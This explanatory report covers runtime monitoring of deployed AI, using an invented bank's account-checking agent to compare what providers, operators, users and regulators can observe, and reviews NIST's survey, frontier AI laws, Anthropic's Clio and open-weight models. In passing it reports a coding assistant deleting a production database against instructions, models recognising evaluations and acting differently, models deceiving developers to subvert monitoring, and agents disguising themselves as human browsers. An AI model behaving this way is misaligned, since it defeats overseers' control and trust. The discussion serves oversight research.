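# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI by its operators and users, alongside provider and regulatory oversight

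## What runtime monitoring is and who can do it

Runtime monitoring means observing an AI system in real use, comparing the observations with what was expected, and responding to the result. It applies both to simple models, such as one that scores loan applications, and to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling software tools. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before they monitored AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice to the quality-assurance methods that software developers were settling on by 2008, and adds that the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require. Several parties can monitor the same system, and each sees a different part of it.

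### The four steps

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs an agent that checks new customers before opening their accounts. The agent reads the application, examines the identity document, checks the name against a sanctions list and recommends accepting or refusing the customer. The bank built the agent on a language model that runs on a provider's computers, and reaches the model through the provider's interface. The agent handles 2,000 applications a day and takes 25 steps on each, or 50,000 steps a day. In 0.2% of applications, or four a day, it makes a serious error, such as accepting a forged passport or refusing an honest person whose name resembles one on the list.

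To monitor this agent, the bank first has to *record* the messages, the tool calls (requests to run software, such as the sanctions lookup) and whatever the tools return. The linked record of all the steps in one task is called a trace. The bank then *tests* the trace against an expectation, for example that the agent consults the sanctions list before it recommends acceptance. If the trace fails the test, the monitor sends an *alert* to someone with the authority to act, and that person (or software following a fixed rule) *responds* by holding the account, correcting the decision or switching the agent off. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) similarly lists automated logging, alert thresholds, escalation paths and named staff who deal with anomalies.

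Not everyone includes the last two steps. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation, which covers only recording and testing. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for agents, likewise separates behaviour monitoring from policy checks, content guardrails and access control. Monitoring in this narrower sense can leave a bank with a record of a problem but no plan for fixing it. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

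The test step has an exact form. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, treat the model as a black box $M$ that receives an input $i_t$ at each time step $t$ and produces an output $o_t = M(h_t)$, where $h_t = (i_1, o_1, \ldots, i_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, i_t)$ is the history so far. A test is then a function

$$f: (I \times O)^+ \to V$$

from any non-empty sequence of inputs and outputs to a verdict, which might be "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". Because $f$ takes only inputs and outputs, a company can apply it to a model whose weights and source code it has never seen.

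The third verdict matters because a finite record can't show violations of every rule. If the rule is that an agent must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation, the record shows a violation as soon as an unauthorised one goes through. But if the rule is that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice, no finite record can show a violation, because the payment might still come. An operator who wants an alert for late payment has to add a deadline to the rule.

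Rules also differ in how much of the trace they need. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the monitors read user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. Checking a limit on transaction size requires only the current call, while checking where the agent got a payee's details also requires the earlier steps. Formal rules of this kind cannot determine whether the agent's letter to a refused applicant is misleading, because that depends on the meaning of free text.

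Evaluation before release runs the system on prepared cases, before any customer depends on it, while monitoring examines the system in actual use. Monitoring is more like a periodic audit. Alamdari and colleagues use the same method for both, applying it to old logs in an audit and to live events in monitoring. An auditor who goes through the bank's logs once a quarter could find the same violations as a runtime monitor, but weeks after the bank opened the accounts, when it is too late to intervene. Workshop participants asked NIST how monitoring and auditing differ, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship between them as an open question.

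### The parties

A *provider* develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. An *operator* runs an AI system for its own purposes. A *user* interacts with the system directly. An *affected person* is someone the system makes decisions about or acts on, whether or not they use it. *Regulators* are the public authorities that enforce the rules. In the example, the model company is the provider, the bank is the operator, the clerk who works through the agent's recommendations is the user, and the applicant is the affected person. An applicant who chatted with the agent would also be a user.

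The EU AI Act uses different terms for some of these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". "Operator" is the Act's collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. So the bank, an operator in the ordinary sense, is a deployer under the Act. The regulator that monitors products in use is the "market surveillance authority", a national body. Article 3 mentions affected persons in its definition of AI literacy but does not define them separately.

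The bank may well hold two roles at once. Under the Act, providers include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The bank assembled its agent from another company's model, so it is plausibly the provider of the agent, while the model company is the provider of the model. Outsourcing makes the roles harder to assign, because the Act also counts anyone who "has an AI system developed" as a provider, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the phrase leaves open how much control over the contractor is required. Roles are no clearer in the research literature, where Alamdari and colleagues use "user" to mean the company building the product, or an outside developer or evaluator.

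For a single application to the invented bank, the parties could observe roughly the following.

| Party | Could observe | Could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The text that the bank sends to the model, the model's replies, and similar traffic from other customers | What the bank's software did between calls; whether the decision was right |
| Operator (the bank) | The application, all 25 steps as its own software carried them out, the decision, and any later complaint or fraud loss | The inside of the model; changes that the provider does not announce |
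| User (the clerk) | The recommendation and as much of the file as the bank's screen shows | Most of the 25 steps, unless the bank displays them |
| Affected person (the applicant) | The decision, and the truth about his or her own identity | How the agent reached the decision, or that an agent was involved |
| Regulator | Nothing while the agent runs; later, reports, complaints and documents it requests | Errors that nobody reports |

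Suppose at step 14 the agent mistakes an applicant for a namesake on the sanctions list and recommends refusal. The provider's computers process ordinary, fluent text. The bank's log shows a lookup that returned a match, and the clerk reads "sanctions match" and agrees. Only the applicant knows the match is wrong, and she has only a letter of refusal. The bank learns the ground truth (the correct answer to check the output against) only if she complains. If the agent instead accepts a forged passport, the bank may learn the truth months later through a fraud loss, because that applicant has every reason to keep quiet.

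*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information available after release into three kinds: data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on use within a particular application, and data on impacts and incidents. In the bank's case, the provider holds most of the first kind, the bank holds most of the second, and the data on impacts and incidents starts with the applicants.

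### Why testing before release does not suffice

Part of the reason is that a small trial can miss rare errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, a trial on 500 applications contains one serious error on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.998^{500}$, or about 37%. The bank could therefore find no serious errors in the trial and then make four on an average first day.

The same agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where a model had a setting for deliberate randomness, they turned it to zero. They scored outcome consistency on each task as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always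 succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including those released in 2026, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 50 repeated tasks, where the share with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% depending on the model. In a set of 87 tasks, one model, Sonnet, passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

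On its own, though, this is an argument for better testing, since evaluators can run each task many times before release, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. The case for monitoring rests more heavily on what changes after release, when organisations migrate databases, revise the formats in which programs exchange data, and customers phrase things in their own way. The same experiments give mixed evidence on how well models handle such changes. Most models still performed well when the researchers injected tool failures or renamed data fields, although the researchers caution that they tested only some of the shifts that occur in practice. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced performance more, by amounts that varied widely between models.

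The people and documents that reach the system change as well. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that a change in the inputs and a decline in performance are separate questions that need separate statistical tests. The bank might receive twice as many foreign passports without making more errors, or it might make more errors on the same mix of documents. Either change can happen after launch, when tests run before launch can't detect it. Few organisations seem prepared for this, even in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

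New contexts are harder to measure, and the evidence for them consists mostly of incidents. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements. Such cases show that systems fail in service after their makers judged them fit, but not how often. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

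Relying on test scores can also make it hard to notice when they stop predicting real outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) describes a company that uses such scores to decide which changes to its customer-support agent to release, and then measures real outcomes only for the changes it still sends to a live trial. If high-scoring changes stop solving customers' problems, the data from the remaining trials can look the same as before. The paper's remedy is to put a random fraction of the approved changes through a live trial anyway. The bank could similarly have staff recheck a random sample of finished applications, but serious errors are so rare that rechecking 100 applications a day would find one every five days on average, provided the staff recognised it.

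### NIST's survey and the question of responsibility

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, describes what practitioners monitor and the obstacles they face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists in the first, 26 outside experts in the second and 157 people at a larger meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) Staff also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report carefully documents what practitioners were worried about in mid-2025, but it does not measure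 how often monitoring fails, and its evidence predates the latest growth in the use of agents.

The reviewers arrived at six categories of monitoring.

| Category | Question | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting when a model has become stale |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Measuring downtime during particular kinds of task |
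| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Tracking how well people and the AI perform together over time |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Checking whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Checking use against the model company's acceptable use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Finding out which side effects of use the system can register |

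Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The bank's wrongful refusal is a failure of functionality, and it is also a human-factors problem if the clerk approved it without checking. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

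The report does not answer the question of who should do the monitoring. Participants raised it several times, asking who should monitor, who is responsible for putting incidents right, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One asked how to reduce the burden on end users. Participants also said they could see little of the systems that other companies supply, which limits who could do the monitoring.

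Other recent documents divide the work but do not fully settle who does what. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the major regulations and standards typically give primary responsibility to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, but effective monitoring also depends on reports from users, auditors, researchers and incident databases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, spreads responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source communities, on the grounds that no single actor can ensure their reliability. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) is more specific about health care, with developers tracking drift and system stability and the adopting organisations looking after the safety of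 clinical workflows or users.

That last split would only partly suit the bank. The provider is well placed to notice drift in the model itself, but a change in the mix of applicants appears first in the bank's own files. The provider handles the bank's requests alongside those of many other customers and has no record of what a normal day at the bank looks like.

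## Why oversight of deployed AI centres on providers and regulators

Recent laws on advanced AI put most of their duties on providers, and providers also use some of the best-documented methods for monitoring AI in use. There are several reasons for this focus on providers, but some of them explain only why providers are convenient to supervise, without showing that providers can see what goes wrong.

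### How the work fell to providers

Oversight centres on providers partly because there are few enough of them for a regulator to keep in regular contact with, which it could not do with every firm that runs a chatbot. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) name seven companies that are building their business on huge quantities of internet data. They also report that every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms, used systems such as GPT-4 by March 2024.

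Having few providers to oversee helps a regulator only if those providers stay in contact with their customers. Developers of open-weight models publish the model, so anyone can download it and run it elsewhere. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer of an open-weight model may know less about its daily use than even the smallest operator does.

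Providers also have the model, a large store of conversations and the specialists to study them. Workshop participants said that qualified experts were hard to hire, and one warned that an organisation without enough of them could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Access to the model is a good reason for oversight to centre on providers, since the bank in the earlier example could not see inside it however many engineers it hired. Access to logs is a weaker reason, since the bank's own record of each application is fuller than the provider's.

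Operators may also not want to pay for monitoring. One participant said that without "customer buy-in", customers had no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature. Others called comprehensive monitoring expensive, especially for long agent tasks or when a person has to check the results. These remarks do not measure what operators spend.

The bank example suggests a narrower version of the claim, that operators have the least incentive to look for errors that mainly harm someone else. The bank loses money if its agent accepts a forged passport, so it has a reason to look for that error. It has less reason to look for honest applicants the agent refused, because the applicants bear most of the harm. This problem isn't limited to operators, since the participant who complained of too few incentives to worry about harm to people was talking about AI makers as well as deployers.

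Product-safety law is another cause. It traditionally requires a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it, and the EU AI Act borrows much of that structure. The Act makes "post-market monitoring" a duty of the provider, even when the system is running on someone else's premises. The product-safety tradition helps to explain why this duty falls on providers, but it can't explain why monitoring after release would be neglected, because product regulation continues after the sale. Stein and Dunlop point out that the US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of drugs across the population, and that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths by investigating accidents, though only in high-income countries.

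### Laws written around the frontier model

The most direct cause is that legislators, worried about what the most capable models might make possible, wrote rules about building and releasing them. California is the clearest example. In its analysis *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces the state's law to a 2024 bill on preventing catastrophic harm from "frontier models", the largest and most powerful AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, convened a working group, and signed a successor bill in September 2025.

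The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

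New York and Illinois followed. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 is the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), although the audit duty begins only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Illinois obligations apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

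The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

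| Law or agreement | Whom it binds | What it requires once systems are in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of such models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | For systemic-risk models, tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
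| New York, RAISE Act | The same groups | Reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Reporting incidents, and a yearly outside audit of the developer's compliance |
| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

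These provisions assign no monitoring to operators such as the bank. The bank's four serious errors a day add up to about 1,460 a year, but even a provider that knew of every one would not have to report them in California or New York, because wrongly refusing someone an account is not a critical safety incident.

One type of critical safety incident does concern monitoring directly, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause would not apply if the same model deceived the bank's monitor instead. Every three months or so, large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the law requires no such regular reports on use by customers.

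Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. California's emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same distinction.

Some AI law does cover operators. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, thought SB 53 unusual because it dealt with developers instead of the businesses that deploy AI tools. The EU AI Act also gives operators of high-risk systems some monitoring duties, but lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Operators may also benefit indirectly from rules for developers. In *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Shumaker says that the Illinois duties fall on very large developers, "not ordinary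 business users", but expects the new audits and disclosures to change the contracts that those users sign.

### What providers monitor, and how

Much of a provider's monitoring is meant to detect misuse of its own service. Software labels conversations as acceptable or not, designated staff review some of those flagged, and the provider can close accounts that break its rules. Stein and Dunlop mention companies that scan chats to find and remove state-backed hackers. Providers publish some of these cases in threat reports, such as OpenAI's May 2024 report on covert influence operations. Outsiders can learn from these reports which methods of abuse a provider has found, but not how much abuse it has missed.

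Checking conversations one at a time doesn't reveal how people use a system overall, and no staff could read millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that the AI company Anthropic built for this purpose. Clio uses language models to summarise large numbers of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in five steps:

1. It extracts "facets" from each conversation. Ordinary code counts the turns, for example, while a model writes a short description of the topic and leaves out private details.
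2. It converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings lie close together, and sorts them into groups with a standard method called k-means clustering.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private information.
4. It arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so that "writing assistance" might contain "assistance writing a dark comedy".
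5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language, growth rate or other facets.

Clio also protects users by discarding any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right high-level category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private data in the final groups. Anthropic ran both tests itself, and it offers no formal mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study from outside the company, challenges Clio's privacy protection by examining how to extract private information from such summaries.

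A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, the bank could summarise its 2,000 daily applications for about a dollar, although a 25-step trace might be much longer than a chat. Computing costs alone therefore seem unlikely to explain why operators leave this kind of analysis to providers, and the specialists who interpret the results cost far more.

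When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts, and has people review suspicious groups before it acts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

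Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the models that label conversations as harmful or harmless. A version of Claude rated how concerning each conversation in a sample was, and the researchers compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, group by group. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to likely mistakes. The classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in one group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged some requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information.

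### What zero data retention removes

Under a zero-data-retention contract, a provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies once it has processed them. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, because the text is on its computers at that moment. But if it learns of a new kind of abuse in June, it can't search the customer's requests from May. It also can't combine weeks of that customer's traffic with other customers' traffic to look for a common pattern.

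Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety runs leave out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with these agreements. Their published usage figures leave out far more, since they cover only individual users of Claude's free and Pro versions and exclude every business that connects its own software to the model. The figures would therefore exclude an organisation like the bank whatever its contract said about retention.

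A bank has good reason to want such a contract, since it would otherwise leave passport details on another company's computers. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons. The provider may therefore see the least of the uses in which an error would do the most harm. Even when a provider keeps the text, privacy commitments to business customers can prevent it from sharing what it knows, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. With zero retention, the operator's log may be the only lasting record, and if the operator doesn't keep one, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

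### The case for concentrating oversight, and the reply

Anthropic's cases show that central monitoring can detect patterns across accounts that a single operator can't see. The network of keyword accounts was visible only to someone who could compare them. If each account had belonged to a different small business with its own careful monitor, every monitor would have seen harmless requests for keywords, and none would have raised an alert.

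A provider can also fix a fault once for everyone. Clio showed that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. If Anthropic corrects such a classifier, every account it screens is covered. If each operator had to find the gap separately, many would lack the data or staff.

Sometimes the operator is the one misusing the system. The resellers controlled their own records and had no reason to report themselves. A fraudulent lender could likewise keep perfect logs of an agent that deceives customers and never show anyone those logs. Monitoring by operators offers no protection in these cases, so it can't replace monitoring by providers. Provider monitoring also has gaps, since a determined abuser can switch to an open-weight model or, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, split a harmful task across requests to different models.

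However, a provider usually doesn't know the local purpose of a request, the correct answer or the eventual outcome. The false alarms over CVs show why purpose matters. A page listing someone's addresses and past employers might come from an attempt to track that person or from an ordinary job application. The recruitment firm that sent it would know which, but the provider has to guess from the text.

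The provider's measure of correctness can also be indirect. In the test of the safety classifiers, the "ground truth" was another model's rating. That may be good enough for recognising explicit fiction, but no rating of the text could reveal that the bank's applicant was not the person on the sanctions list. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio analyses conversations, not what people do afterwards, and can't identify rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. The bank's four daily errors would look much like the other 1,996 applications. According to a transparency study cited by Rao and colleagues, developers learn how their model is used only if a deployer monitors that use or passes on what its customers report.

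Stein and Dunlop argue for collecting information after release because knowledge is divided in this way. They add that no examination before release can measure harm to society as a whole. They want the three kinds of information described earlier: who uses AI, how they use it and what harm results. No single party holds all of it. In 2024 they found that companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary schemes. The state laws have since made some reports compulsory, but only for the most serious incidents.

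Their remedy is for governments to set standards, require reporting and give outside researchers access. As a precedent, they cite the UK's Office for National Statistics, which continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies. They also warn that a government that scanned people's chats would limit political freedom, and they mention the option of monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Most of their proposals would send information to regulators, researchers and the public. They say less about what a provider should tell the bank, which can't properly investigate a wrongful refusal unless it knows which model handled the application and whether that model had recently changed.

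## What operators can see of a system supplied by others

Whether the bank can find out which model handled an application depends largely on how it obtained the model. An organisation's staff can use a consumer app, such as a public chatbot. Software the organisation bought for another purpose can include an AI feature, such as a customer database that drafts emails. The organisation can write its own software and connect it to a model through the provider's programming interface, as the bank did. It can rent a model that a cloud company runs on the cloud company's servers. Or it can download an open-weight model and run it on machines it controls.

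| What the operator sees | Consumer app | Feature in bought software | Provider's interface | Cloud-hosted model | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What staff keep or the account lets them export | What the vendor shows, often without the vendor's own instructions to the model | Everything its software sends | Everything its software sends | Everything |
| Outputs | As for inputs | What appears in the product | Everything the provider returns | Everything the cloud company returns | Everything |
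| Tool calls | What the app displays | What the vendor logs and shares | All that its own software runs; others only as reported | The same | All |
| Full reasoning | All, a summary or nothing, as the app's maker chooses | At most what the vendor receives and passes on | All, a summary or nothing, as the provider chooses | Depends on the model and the host | All the text the model generates |
| Provider's safety verdicts | Refusals and warnings | Perhaps only a failed request | Refusals, plus any labels the provider returns | The same, plus any from the host's own filters | None, because the provider checks nothing |
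| Exact model version | Often just a product name | Often unknown, as the vendor may switch models | The version name, without proof of what runs behind it | The same | The exact file |
| Patterns across other customers | None | None | None | None | None |

The entries for reasoning and versions depend most on the supplier's terms, which differ between products and can change during a contract. So two operators on the same route may see different things.

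The programming interface gives operators a fairly full view because their software sits between the user and the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a typical request through eight stages. The user sends a prompt, the application looks up the available tools, and it passes both to the model. The model replies with a plan for using the tools. The application runs them, assembles a final prompt from the results, receives the answer and delivers it to the user. An operator that wrote the application can record each exchange. The main exception is a tool that the provider runs, such as a built-in web search, because the operator gets only what the provider sends back.

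When AI comes inside bought software, the vendor's application sits between the operator and the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Breeze, a tool from the business-software company HubSpot. Customers build agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompts, and Breeze automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate everything customers will do with their agents. Customers can't inspect the model, so one investigating an error would have to ask HubSpot, which might in turn have to ask OpenAI.

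An operator sees much the same thing whether it uses a model through a cloud company or through the developer's own interface, but the developer may see less when the model runs in the cloud company's service. If the cloud company doesn't share the traffic, the developer can't compare that customer's requests with anyone else's, and only the cloud company could spot a network of abusive accounts.

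Safety verdicts are hard for operators to see on every route that has them. The recruitment firm whose CVs set off false alarms might notice a few refused requests, but it would notice nothing if the provider flagged the CVs for later review without blocking them.

### What suppliers disclose about reasoning and versions

Two indices give some idea of how often suppliers fill these gaps. For the first, Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 items of information on each. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents' behaviour.

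The study found that 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the agents aimed at businesses, it was unclear from the public documents whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

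These counts may understate what customers get, since some features may appear only in documents for paying customers. The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers commented substantively on only four of the 30. The counts may also overstate what operators can use. Reasoning shown on a clerk's screen is little help to the bank a month later unless someone can export it.

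*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop the underlying models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

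All 13 companies published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions. A change log lists the changes a company chooses to announce. The bank can learn from a versioning protocol whether the name in its settings refers to one fixed model or to whichever is newest. Wan and colleagues warn that without a protocol, businesses building on a model may struggle to make sure they are using the right version.

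Even with a clear protocol, operators have to trust the provider. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a company that serves its model through an interface can change what it serves without its customers' involvement. They add that the usual measurements of speed and error rates don't explain why a system has started to behave differently. An operator that wants to verify the version independently has to test the model's behaviour.

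The companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The spread between companies is more informative than the fall. IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that companies can disclose much more than most of them do.

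The index measures what companies tell the public, and a large customer may learn more under contract. But public information is a poor substitute for what the bottom row of the table lists. Companies met an average of only 25% of the indicators on usage data, and none published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

### Why hidden reasoning makes failures hard to diagnose

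Many current models write intermediate text, known as reasoning or a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the bank investigates the refusal of the applicant whom its agent confused with a namesake on the sanctions list. The agent's trace contains the record that the lookup returned at step 14, which gives a different date of birth from hers, and the agent's recommendation to refuse her.

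At least three mistakes could have led the model to wrongly match the customer to someone on the sanctions list. It may never have compared the dates. It may have read 03/04 on the passport as 4 March instead of 3 April. Or it may have noticed that the dates differed and treated a matching name as sufficient. The first mistake calls for a rule requiring the comparison, the second for a clearer date format, and the third for better instructions on what counts as a match. The bank might be able to tell which fix to try from the model's full reasoning, but not from a summary such as "checked the sanctions list and found a match", which would fit all three mistakes.

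Without the reasoning, the bank can still run the application again with the dates written out in words and see whether the recommendation changes. But a model's output can vary from run to run, so a few replays can mislead. If the mistake occurs in one run in five, there is about an 11% chance that it won't appear in ten replays ($0.8^{10}$). The bank also needs access to the model that made the original mistake. If the provider has since replaced it, replays without the mistake may only mean that the new model behaves differently.

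Full reasoning is limited as evidence because the text may leave out whatever determined the answer. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found early promise in monitoring chains of thought but called for more work on how to build such monitors. For the bank, the reasoning would be most useful as a source of explanations to test by replay, and a summary provides fewer of them.

### How open weights reverse the position

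An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record all the text the model generates, including its reasoning, and examine the model's internal calculations. It can keep the same model file for years and rerun old cases on it. It can also confirm that the file is the one it tested by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The provider can't see how the system is used, so it can't screen prompts, spot a pattern across accounts or tell the operator about a problem another customer found. If it publishes a corrected model, the old one keeps running until the operator replaces it. The operator also becomes responsible for all the monitoring the provider would have done on its own service, including running any safety classifier. Complete access may be worth that extra work for a bank with its own specialists, but a small firm without them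 could end up with a system that nobody monitors.

Operators also can't tell from the file how the developer made the model. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a matching hash is not evidence that a developer trained the model as it claims. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Operators of open-weight models usually lack such access too. Wan and colleagues' index includes five companies whose flagship models are open-weight, and only IBM gave any third party direct access to its training data.

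A company can release a model's weights without being open in other respects. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30 out of 100 on the index, below the overall mean. Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero on post-deployment monitoring, a group of indicators that includes policies for reporting flaws and protocols for disclosing incidents.

### AI that staff use without approval

The five routes give the organisation some view only if it knows its staff are using them. Rao and colleagues report that employees who have approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some questions. A workshop participant described one difficulty for employers as "Not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

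Suppose the bank's clerk finds the official agent slow and pastes an applicant's details into a chatbot on her own phone. The bank has no record of the prompt, the answer or the model. Its zero-data-retention contract doesn't cover her account, so the chatbot company may keep passport details that the bank's own provider would have had to delete. The company may see the conversation, but it looks like an ordinary consumer's. If the answer influences the clerk's decision, the bank will still record the decision as her judgement alone.

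Agents that operate a web browser could make this harder to detect. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary browsers and worked from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could check. If the clerk let such an agent work in the bank's customer system under her own login, the system might log every click as hers.

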